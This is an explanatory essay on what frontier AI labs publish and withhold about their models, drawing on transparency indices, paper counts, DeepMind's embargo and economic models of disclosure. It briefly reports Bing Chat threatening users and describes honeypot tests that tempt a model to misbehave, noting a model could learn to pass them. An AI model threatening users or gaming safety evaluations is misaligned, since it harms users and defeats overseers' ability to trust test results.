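# What frontier AI labs publish and withhold, and what their choices reveal about the cost of secrecy

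## Why are labs' publication choices read as evidence?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies practice selective publication. They release a good deal of research, from studies of how models improve with size to long accounts of safety tests, but deliberately withhold most of what a competitor would need to build the same model.

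Outsiders treat what a lab publishes and withholds as evidence of what it considers valuable. If a company publishes one finding and withholds another, the difference may reflect how useful its managers think each would be to a rival. One debate within AI safety depends on such estimates. It concerns whether secrecy harms work on making AI systems behave well more than work on making them powerful, which the people withholding the findings are best placed to know.

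### What a lab can disclose or hide

A language model is a very long list of numbers, which researchers call parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and four things mostly determine their values.

The architecture specifies which operations the model performs on its input, in what order, and how large each part is. The data mixture specifies the sources of training data and their proportions, such as how much is computer code, web text or books. The training recipe is the full set of choices that produces a model, including the settings of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights after each batch of examples), the stages of training and their order, and the reinforcement learning methods that reward some outputs over others. Improvements in capability come increasingly from refinements after the main training run, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*,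 a news account of an international scientific assessment.

The fourth, compute, is the amount of arithmetic that training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to the blog Inside Privacy's summary of the same assessment, the largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP.

Labs also make discoveries about these ingredients. A scaling study measures how performance changes with model size, data or compute. An efficiency method gets the same performance from less compute, memory or time. Both usually count as capabilities research, which is meant mainly to make models more capable. Alignment research is meant mainly to make models behave as intended. Safety research is a broader term that also covers misuse and testing. Interpretability research examines what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. Labs usually classify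 it as safety research, though an engineer could also use it to build a better model.

The type of document also matters, because some types leave a company freer to choose what to disclose. A conference paper has to get past outside reviewers, who will want enough detail about the method to judge the result. A technical report typically accompanies a new model, and the company alone decides what goes into it. A system card describes the risks a lab looked for in a model and the safeguards it added. A blog post can contain anything. A lab can also release open weights, making a model's trained parameters available for download, with or without explaining how it produced them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* says that "open-sourcing" in AI usually means giving the public free access to a model's architecture and weights. Someone can therefore have a complete working model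 without knowing anything about its data mixture or training recipe.

### From the Transformer to GPT-4

In 2017, AI labs normally published their research. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* described the leading developers then as highly but not maximally open. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, sometimes with the source code.

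A paper from Google that June shows how far the habit went. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind GPT-4 and much else. Earlier language systems mostly used recurrent networks, which need the result for one word before they can start on the next. The Transformer compares all positions in a text with one another directly, so many processors can work on the text at once. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, as *Deep Learning for Physicists (2026)* explains, so a text twice as long needs four times as many.

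Vaswani and colleagues gave away nearly everything. They named their training data, a standard set of about 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and a larger English-French one. They listed the number of layers, the optimiser settings and the schedule for the learning rate, down to its 4,000 warm-up steps, and they linked to the code. Their larger model took three and a half days on eight graphics processors, or about $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. A competitor with one suitable machine could have repeated the work within the week. (The biggest runs of 2025 used more than four million times as much compute, so a full recipe published today would be of direct use to far fewer people.)

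OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with openness as part of its identity. In the launch announcement, which the Future of Life Institute reposted, the founders promised that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. OpenAI also said on an early mission page that it would not "keep information private for private benefit", but that in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when they raised safety concerns.

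In its 2018 charter, OpenAI forecast that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. The forecast attributes the reduction only to safety and security, not to commercial rivalry.

The first real test came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would release a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withhold the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It quoted its charter, called the decision an experiment, and admitted that some other researchers could reproduce the work anyway.

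OpenAI then began a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions of the model over time. In May it released a version with 345 million parameters and gave the bigger ones to selected partners. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explained that the purpose was to allow time between releases to analyse risks and benefits. OpenAI released the full model, with code and weights, that November, by which time others had released larger models. Whatever its effect on public debate, withholding the full model for nine months had kept few capabilities from others.

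By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) discloses little about how the model was built. It describes GPT-4 as a Transformer trained first to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on public and licensed data, then adjusted with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers as the training signal. Citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, OpenAI gave no further details of architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method.

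It still published a scaling study in the same document. Before the training run finished, OpenAI's engineers forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from small models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. They fitted the curve

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is compute, $a$ and $b$ set how fast the loss falls, and $c$ is the part that no amount of compute removes. The forecast was very accurate. But the graph that shows this measures compute on a scale where GPT-4 equals 1. A reader can check how well the method worked and cannot find out how much computing the model took, nor the fitted values of $a$, $b$ and $c$. It is selective publication inside a single figure.

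Competition was the main one of the two stated reasons, although OpenAI's charter, published less than five years earlier, had not mentioned it as a motive. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, said in an interview that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Mollman (2023) quoted this alongside the company's founding promises in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*.

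Like OpenAI, other developers have become more selective about what they release. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) dates the change to around 2020, before which code, models and methods were broadly available for most of the best systems. Google DeepMind later put some of its papers under embargo, which meant a fixed delay between finishing a paper and being allowed to release it.

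### Reading choices instead of statements

Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people value from their choices rather than their words. For example, if a baker shares her soup recipe but keeps her bread recipe secret, her customers conclude that she thinks the bread is what brings them in, even though she has never said so.

It is very tempting to read frontier labs' publication choices as evidence, partly because the labs know things nobody else does. An outsider can only guess how much a rival would gain from seeing GPT-4's data mixture, but people at OpenAI know what it took to arrive at it and how much worse the alternatives were. If they act on that knowledge, their choices about what to publish reveal some of it.

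The other reason is that a lab's statements about openness are weak evidence of what it will publish. In an early internal email, which OpenAI made public during its dispute with its co-founder Elon Musk and which VentureBeat reported, Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to be less open as the organisation got closer to building AI. He wrote that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Someone who believed the public promises of those years would not have predicted how little the GPT-4 report disclosed. Bostrom, who was outside the organisation, had noticed the same motive. Researchers like employers who let them publish, because publishing builds a reputation, and he thought this probably mattered most to the most talented young researchers. A lab can therefore favour openness because it helps with hiring, without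 believing that openness is good for the world.

Publishing a useful method can hurt a lab's business in a way that praising openness doesn't, because rivals can use the method. The amount a company expects to lose this way is its competitive loss. A lab that publishes anyway presumably thinks either that this loss is small or that something else, such as easier hiring, makes up for it.

Silence is harder to interpret because a lab can have several reasons for it. OpenAI's decision not to disclose its training data could reflect concerns about competition, safety or legal risk, and the omission alone does not show which. Some critics suspected that OpenAI hid the data because it included copyrighted work. When Vincent asked about this in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld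 it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether the data was free of pirated material.

There is also evidence that labs withhold things of little use to a rival. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) describes how a team from Stanford, MIT and Princeton scored ten companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, most of which the team chose so as not to conflict with competitive interests. The best company scored 54 and the worst 12. The companies did not disclose their labour practices, for example, which seem of little use to a competitor. They seem more likely to have withheld these out of embarrassment or lack of interest than to protect a valuable secret. Any inference from what labs withhold therefore needs conditions that rule out such explanations.

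### The asymmetry claim

Labs' publication choices seem to bear on a dispute about whose work secrecy hinders. According to the asymmetry claim, secrecy slows alignment research more than it slows capabilities research.

A frontier lab has its own staff, data and processors, so it can keep improving its models even if every rival stops publishing. But much alignment research depends on people in universities and small organisations who cannot train such models themselves and need to know how others made them. Critics of the GPT-4 report made similar arguments. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI told Vincent that without knowing the training data, people could not tell where the model would fail. He compared the model to a self-driving car that might never have trained in snow. William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest fixes. Casper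 and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some of its users in early 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its cause.

Sutskever conceded that there was "merit" in the idea that open models help people develop safeguards, and OpenAI gave certain academic and research institutions access to its systems for that reason. Such access lets researchers probe a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show them what in the training produced that behaviour.

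The reply is that capabilities progress also depends on open science. For example, OpenAI built GPT-4, its most closely guarded model at the time, on the Transformer, an architecture that Google had published in full. If Google had kept the Transformer secret, its competitors would have had to find it, or something as good, on their own. OpenAI made a related point when it announced GPT-2, saying that the innovations behind such systems are so central to AI research that controlling work on them would slow the whole field.

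Bostrom offers a more precise version of the reply. He expected safety work to be fairly open in any case, so a general increase in openness would help it less than it helped other AI research. By the same reasoning, a general increase in secrecy should hurt capabilities research more than safety research, which is the opposite of the asymmetry claim. This inference holds only if safety work stays open while everything else closes, and only if safety researchers can manage without the recipes. Bostrom favoured letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work, which is compatible with his argument because a lab can open that part alone.

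The labs' publication choices look relevant because labs do both capabilities and alignment research and decide what to release from each. A lab that publishes a capabilities finding fears losing roughly what its rivals would gain. A lab that keeps its recipe secret for competitive reasons is therefore acting as if secrecy slows other people's capabilities research quite a lot, which on its face counts against the asymmetry claim. But the same secrecy may also delay an alignment researcher at a university. That delay does little or no harm to the lab's competitive position, so it could be large without much affecting what the lab chooses to publish.

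## What do labs publish, what do they withhold, and who decides?

When a frontier lab releases a new model, it tends to publish a long account of how it tested the model and a short one of how it built it. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, for example, the sections on training data and process, on crowd workers and on usage policy all start on page 10, so the account of data and training takes up less than a page. The evaluations cover software engineering, mathematics, computer use, healthcare, the life sciences and other areas.

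Anthropic also describes its training data in very general terms. In June 2026 it said that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, were trained on a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic (computer-generated) data. A competitor could have guessed everything on this list and would learn more from the proportions.

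Anthropic was more forthcoming about the model's faults. It reported that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than before, and that it needed to improve in some areas of child safety. Changes to the standing instructions on claude.ai had largely dealt with these problems, and Anthropic planned to address them when training later models.

OpenAI's documents for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, show a similar imbalance. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which are just the names of the main stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes testing in much more detail. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training, and how training related to its honeypot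 evaluation, which gives a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Outside researchers need to know this because a good result means little if training has already taught the model how to pass. OpenAI also added that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content they use to train general-purpose models. To comply, OpenAI published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers the types and quantities of data behind the model. Because the law required this summary, it doesn't show that OpenAI has become more willing to disclose its data since 2023, when it refused to describe its dataset in the GPT-4 report.

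The table below compares five labs. The year in each cell is that of the model, study or assessment. "Index" means Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of a scoring exercise begun in 2023. Labs usually publish research on scaling, efficiency and interpretability separately from their models, so those three rows give one well-known example per lab where there is one.

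| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size | No points for model information (Index, 2025) | Some points for model information (Index, 2025) | No points for model information (Index, 2025) | Visible in Llama 4's open weights (2025) | No points for model information (Index, 2025) |
| Data mixture | Types and quantities, under EU law (2026) | Broad types of source (2026) | Broad types of source (2025) | Broad types of source (2025) | Broad types of source (2025) |
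| Training recipe | Names of the main stages (2026) | Under a page, together with data (2026) | Outline (2025) | Outline (2025) | Outline (2025) |
| Compute | Little (2025) | Little (2025) | Little (2025) | Processor hours for Llama 4 (2025) | Little (2025) |
| Scaling studies | Forecast of GPT-4's loss, without the fitted values (2023) | Effects of repeating training data (2022) | Best balance of model size and data (2022) | Forecasts of Llama 3's test scores (2024) | None well known |
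| Efficiency methods | Attention that skips most pairs of positions (2019) | None well known | A small model drafts text and a large one checks it (2023) | Predicting several tokens at once (2024) | None well known |
| Interpretability | Search for concepts inside GPT-4 (2024) | Search for concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | Free analysis tools for its Gemma models (2024) | Free tool for tracing information through a model (2024) | None well known |
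| Safety tests | System card, with stated limits of the tests (2026) | System cards, including poor results (2026) | Report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, weeks after release (2025) | Model card for Llama 4 (2025) | Model card for Grok 4 (2025) |

The labs differ most in the first row. Anyone who downloads Llama 4 can see its architecture and size in the files, but Meta withheld most of the data mixture and training recipe.

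### The Transparency Index

The Index covers more companies and several years. A company gets one point for each of the 100 indicators it satisfies. To satisfy the indicator for basic model information, for example, it must disclose the model's input and output types, size, components and architecture. Vaswani and colleagues published roughly this information about the Transformer in 2017 as a matter of course. Stanford CRFM reports that in the 2025 edition, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on every indicator in the model information group, including this one.

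*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies' average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

The companies were more open about test results, but Wan and colleagues found that companies often left out the details an outsider would need to repeat an evaluation. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A model that has seen the questions in training may do well without having the ability the tests are supposed to measure, so withholding training data also makes the published scores harder to interpret.

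Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low position but have little reason to aim for a high one. This seems plausible, but it is a guess about motives based on the rankings of five companies. Anthropic satisfied every indicator that OpenAI did except two, which were a scheme that rewards people for reporting faults in AI systems and a policy on retaining and deleting data. It also satisfied some indicators that OpenAI did not.

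The averages fell by about a third in a year, but for several reasons this doesn't show that AI companies became a third less transparent.

The team changed the indicators for the first time in 2025. It made some harder to satisfy and added new ones on subjects such as how companies acquire data. A company that disclosed the same things as before could therefore have lost points.

The set of companies changed too. The team scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, at 32, 26, 14 and 14. Taking these four out of the 2025 average leaves nine companies with an average of about 49, which is 9 points below the 2024 figure instead of 17 or 18. (The 2024 average included five other companies that the team did not score again, so this is still only a rough comparison.)

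Participation also fell. In 2024 companies had to submit reports on themselves, and used these to publish new information relevant to 16.6 indicators on average. This accounted for much of that year's rise from 37 to 58. In 2025 only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic did not, so the team gathered information about it from public sources. Part of Anthropic's 5-point fall may simply reflect the lack of a report in which to disclose new information.

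Some of the decline is probably real, though. All the companies faced the same new indicators, but Google lost 6 points and Amazon 2, while OpenAI lost 14 and Meta 29. OpenAI and Meta both submitted reports, so their larger falls are not due to missing reports. Some companies have also stopped disclosing particular facts. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 that it had used $6.00 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train its model, but in 2025 it did not disclose its training compute. A case like this is better evidence of growing secrecy than the fall in the average, because it does not depend on how the team wrote the indicators.

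### Counting papers

The Index measures what companies disclose about their main models and their business, so a lab could score badly on it while publishing a great deal of research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and similar output) from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It divided credit for each paper among the authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

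| Company | Citations per paper | Papers | Total citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google DeepMind (with the rest of Google) | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |

Google published about fifteen times as many papers as OpenAI or Anthropic, though it is a far larger and older research organisation. OpenAI and Anthropic published few heavily cited papers. For comparison, the average Stanford paper in the sample had 24 citations.

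The figures for individual companies are rough. Strauss and colleagues took most of their data from OpenAlex, a public database of research, which contained no papers by Anthropic. They collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's publications from the companies' websites instead, but did not do the same for Meta, so its count of 64 papers is probably too low. The citation figures omit one of OpenAI's best-known papers, on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. The researchers also excluded system cards, where labs now report much of their safety testing.

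About one in six of the company papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with one in eight of the university papers. The category includes bias, privacy and policy as well as alignment. Google DeepMind accounts for nearly two thirds of the company papers, so the company figure mainly reflects its work.

Strauss and colleagues then had an OpenAI model sort the safety papers into eight topics, using their titles and abstracts. The companies' work focused on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Google DeepMind also stood out for privacy and security, while universities did most of the influential work on ethics and bias. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues had produced a survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that covered only technical safety research on models before their release. Strauss and colleagues used some of that survey's data and say their results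 broadly agree with it.

The companies published very little about harm from products already in use. A keyword search found 8 company papers on misinformation and 9 on medicine, compared with 53 university papers on each. It found 6 company papers on behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, and only 2 on copyright. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company that publishes research on such harms may give its opponents evidence to use in court. That may well be right, but universities have no products to protect, and these subjects made up only 6% of their papers, compared with 4% for companies. Much of the shortage of research may come from a general lack of interest, or from the difficulty of getting data on how people use the products.

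The number of public papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues suggest that DeepMind may have been publishing less on purpose, and that it was also turning from a research lab into the developer of Gemini, Google's main family of models. But Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published noticeably fewer papers. The universities presumably had not become more secretive, so something else must explain part of the decline, perhaps a delay in adding recent papers to the database.

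In July 2026, the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues posted *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups* on bioRxiv, a site for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. They identified all 317 AI unicorns (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that had existed between 1998 and 2025 and looked for papers in which a company researcher had played a leading part. A report in the journal *Science*, reproduced in the Roughly Daily blog post *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations*, defines a leading part as being first or last author. But a Chinese news report, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), defines it as being first or corresponding author.

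The search found 2,077 papers, 1,389 of them peer-reviewed and 688 preprints. More than half of the companies had none. The top 5% of companies, about 16, had over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone had nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, with about 4,500 employees, only eight people had written five or more papers that met the criterion.

These results are weaker evidence about frontier labs than they seem. The study excludes Google and Meta because they are publicly traded, and so leaves out the company with by far the most papers in Strauss and colleagues' count. Many of the 317 unicorns sell products built on other companies' models and might have little research to publish. The study also did not track blog posts or technical reports. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI platform Hugging Face, quoted in Roughly Daily, speaks of the "blogification" of research. He thinks it matters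 little whether a finding appears in a journal or on a blog, as long as the company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check the work and build on it. By that standard, a journal article could be less open than a blog post, and a count of articles would not show this.

If the study is right that eight of 4,500 people at OpenAI regularly produce papers, publishing in the scientific literature is a specialised activity there and not a normal part of a researcher's job. The count could miss people who mostly write for the company's website or who usually appear in the middle of long author lists.

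### Who decides what comes out

Companies decide what their system cards contain and when to publish them, unless a law requires otherwise. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in early 2025 without a safety report, which Fortune described in April as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google published the report weeks after the model, and an AI governance expert told Fortune it was "meager".

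Labs review research papers internally, and most public information about this review concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it considerably harder to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

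Google DeepMind's best-known new rule was a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers that the company considered strategically sensitive. The embargo was meant to keep competitors from benefiting from the research, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers also needed several approvals to publish.

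DeepMind blocked some papers altogether, including ones with sensitive information about its Gemini models and ones with comparisons that made Gemini look bad, as ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* recounts. It also stopped some papers about vulnerabilities in other developers' systems because it did not want to appear hostile. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the withheld research included weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

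These cases complicate the idea that labs withhold capabilities research and release safety research. A paper on vulnerabilities in a rival's model is safety research by most definitions, and it need not reveal how to build Gemini. Publishing a poor result for Gemini would not help a competitor train a better model, though it might help one win customers. In both cases DeepMind seems to have been protecting its public image or its relations with other companies. The same reviewers may handle these concerns and protect trade secrets.

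The scientists who gave this account were anonymous, and the former employees among them may have had grievances. But DeepMind did not deny that its rules had changed. According to Nolan, it replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. It is therefore fairly certain that the policy became stricter, but the evidence for why DeepMind blocked particular papers is the scientists' testimony.

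ITdaily traces the change to 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. Teams working on Gemini products then got more resources than research teams. So the people who approve papers belong to an organisation whose main task is to make Gemini succeed. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, announced that he would hand operational control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer. Nolan, who covered the handover and a run of staff departures, mentions no change to the publication rules.

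Much less is public about how OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta review papers, and the best evidence is about AI companies in general. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported, after the release of ChatGPT, that top AI companies were asking employees to keep their advances secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. The same companies had attracted academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described companies as still withholding research they might once have shared.

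Neither article reports how many papers a particular lab has withheld or who decided to withhold them, which limits what anyone can learn from counting publications. A lab with 62 public papers could have another ten unpublished or another thousand, and outsiders can't tell a finding that a reviewer blocked from one that nobody had time to write up.

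## What can a decision to publish reveal in principle?

Outsiders can see which findings a lab has published. They need a model of how the lab decides what to publish before they can infer what it believes from those choices. In the simplest model, a lab publishes a finding when it expects to gain more than it loses by publishing.

For a finding $i$, let $B_i$ be everything the lab expects to gain from publishing, in recruiting, reputation and safety. Let $L_i$ be its competitive loss. The lab publishes when

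$$B_i > L_i, \qquad L_i = p_i \times g_i$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that a rival lacks the finding and can use it, and $g_i$ is what the lab loses if so. A brilliant finding can have a small $L$ if every rival already knows it, or if none of them has the hardware to apply it.

Each choice reveals only an inequality between $B$ and $L$, not the size of either. If the lab publishes, $B$ was greater than $L$, and if it withholds, $B$ was no greater than $L$. Even someone who knew $L$ couldn't work out $p$ and $g$ from it, since an expected loss of 2 could be a 20% chance of losing 10 or a 2% chance of losing 100.

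The value of $g$ also depends on what the lab believes about the future. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's stock market filing, says that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. A lab that believes this might assign a very large $g$ to a modest finding about automating research, because a small lead could grow.

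### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up, and the units are arbitrary. Suppose a lab has a scaling study with $p = 0.2$ and $g = 10$, so $L = 2$, and a training recipe with $p = 0.8$ and $g = 50$, so $L = 40$. It publishes the study and withholds the recipe.

If $B$ is the same for both, it lies between 2 and 40. A lab that puts the benefit at 3 would make the same choices as one that puts it at 39.

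An outsider wouldn't normally know either value of $L$, but can still rank the two losses if the benefits are equal. The loss from publishing the study is below $B$ and the loss from publishing the recipe is at or above $B$, so the recipe's loss must be larger. The baker's customers used the same reasoning to conclude that her bread mattered more than her soup. This is probably the most useful inference that publication choices allow.

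The ranking can be wrong if the benefits differ. Suppose the lab also has an interpretability paper with $L = 15$ and $B = 20$, which it publishes, and a trick for saving memory on one kind of chip with $L = 5$ and $B = 3$, which it withholds because few outsiders would care. Someone who assumed equal benefits would conclude that the memory trick was the more valuable secret, although the lab would lose only a third as much by revealing it. The bounds on $B$ also no longer apply to a single value, and we can conclude only that the study's benefit was above 2 and the recipe's was no more than 40.

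Secrets also lose value as competitors catch up. Suppose the recipe's $L$ halves every two months:

$$L(t) = 40 \times 2^{-t/2}$$

where $t$ is the number of months since the lab made the discovery. The loss is 20 after two months, 10 after four and 5 after six. If the lab publishes after six months, $B$ was at least 5.

A lab may delay publishing even when $B$ is above 40, so the delay doesn't show that $B$ was lower. With $B = 50$, the lab would gain a net 10 by publishing immediately and 45 by waiting six months, as long as the finding was still news by then. How long it waits depends on how quickly $B$ falls, for instance because another team might publish the same result first. A fixed delay, such as Google DeepMind's six-month embargo, reveals even less about any one paper because the company sets it for a whole class of papers.

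Some evidence suggests that competitive loss affects decisions about AI. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, found that companies were less likely to open-source a language model the further it outperformed its rivals. This fits the inequality, because a leading model is more likely to contain something rivals lack. But the result is about releasing whole models, and a company could treat papers differently.

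### Verrecchia's model of silence

Economists have long studied the similar problem of when a company will tell investors what it knows. In the simplest case, it tells them everything. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains this with students' grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and students can prove theirs. If only those above 3.8 do so, everyone else will look like a 2.9, the average of the silent group. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 would then rather reveal their grades. Once they do, the silent group looks like a 2.45, and more students have a reason to reveal theirs. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the student with the lowest grade has nothing to gain by revealing it.

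Real companies withhold a lot of information. In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia explained this with a model in which disclosure is costly. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) sets out the model in full. A manager receives a noisy signal of an asset's value and wants the asset's market price to be as high as possible. The manager can reveal the signal or say nothing. Revealing it lowers the asset's value by a fixed amount $c$, because competitors or others can use the information against the company. Traders know this and set the price accordingly.

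Verrecchia showed that for any positive cost there is exactly one threshold. The manager reveals signals above it and withholds those below it. Smith gives a version that leaves out traders' dislike of risk, in which the threshold $T$ satisfies

$$T - c = E[x \mid x \le T]$$

The left side is what a manager at the threshold gets by disclosing. The right side is what the market pays when a manager stays silent, which is the average value of everything at or below the threshold. In the grades example this average is $(2 + T)/2$, so $T = 2 + 2c$. If revealing a grade is equivalent to losing 0.3 points ($c = 0.3$), the threshold is 2.6, and a student with a 2.6 ends up with 2.3 whether or not they reveal it. If $c$ is 0.5, the threshold is 3.0 and half the class stays silent.

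Because disclosure has a cost, traders can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has good news that isn't good enough to justify that cost.

Parts of this fit AI labs well. Google and Meta have public shareholders, and Anthropic is seeking them. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration that precedes a public sale of shares in the United States, is dated October 26. Potential recruits and customers also judge a lab partly on what it shows them, so their role resembles that of Verrecchia's traders.

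His assumption that the cost is the same whatever the signal fits much worse, because a rival gains more from reading a better training recipe. Smith notes that this is a common criticism of the model. Verrecchia later dropped the assumption in *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (2020), written with Kim and Taylor, where the cost of disclosure grows with the manager's information advantage.

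Changing this assumption can change which findings a lab publishes. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news makes it more likely that another party will act against the company. In some of the model's equilibria, the company reveals moderately good news and withholds the best and the worst. Similarly, a lab might withhold its best findings because they would help rivals too much, and its weakest because they would impress nobody. Its published papers would then be a poor guide to the quality of what it knows.

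Smith also distinguishes news that encourages competitors from news that discourages them. Evidence of strong demand for a type of product they also sell may draw competitors in, while evidence that one company is far ahead technically may lead them to cut back. This could help explain why labs advertise a model's test scores but withhold the method behind them, though labs have an obvious reason to show customers good scores anyway.

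Verrecchia also assumed that everyone knows the manager has a signal. This is clearly true for some facts about AI models, since OpenAI must know how many parameters GPT-4 has. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it has made a particular discovery about how GPT-4 works. In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that such doubt can keep companies quiet even when disclosure costs nothing. Suppose half the students in Smith's example have no transcript and no way to prove it. A silent student might then be an average one without a transcript, so everyone who has a transcript with a grade below about 2.83 does better by staying silent.

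Smith suggests explaining a company's silence by the costs of disclosure when it plainly has the information, and using Dye's approach when outsiders can't be sure it does. By this standard, a lab's refusal to state a model's size is better evidence that it sees a cost in disclosure than the absence of a paper on some topic, because the lab knows the size but may have no findings on the topic.

Verrecchia's model can also explain why a company delays disclosure. Zhu points out that if the cost of disclosure falls over time, the threshold falls with it, so the company will eventually reveal what it first withheld, much as in the halving example above. But Zhu adds that a manager with bad news may instead be waiting for good news to offset it. A lab could hold back an unflattering comparison until its next model was ready, and outsiders might mistake the delay for a secret gradually losing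 its value.

### Bargaining with researchers

So far we have treated the lab as a single decision-maker, but researchers often want to publish their discoveries more than their employers do. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) models publication as something that a scientist and a company negotiate along with pay.

The scientist's payoff is

$$U = w + bd$$

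where $w$ is the wage, $d$ is how much the scientist publishes, and $b$ is the value to the scientist of each unit of publication, mostly through professional recognition. The company's payoff is

$$V = \Pi - k - w - F(\Pi - \pi)$$

Here $\Pi$ is its profit if it has the market to itself, $\pi$ is its profit if a rival enters, $k$ is the cost of the research, and $F$ is the probability that a rival enters, which rises with publication. The last term closely resembles $p \times g$. The two sides have equal bargaining power and split whatever they gain by agreeing.

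This example assumes that $\Pi = 100$, $\pi = 40$ and $k = 20$, and that the scientist could get 10 elsewhere and values publishing at 10.

| | Secrecy | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a rival enters | 10% | 20% |
| Company's expected profit before wages | 74 | 68 |
| Wage | 42 | 34 |
| Value of publishing to the scientist | 0 | 10 |
| Scientist's total payoff | 42 | 44 |
| Company's profit after wages | 32 | 34 |

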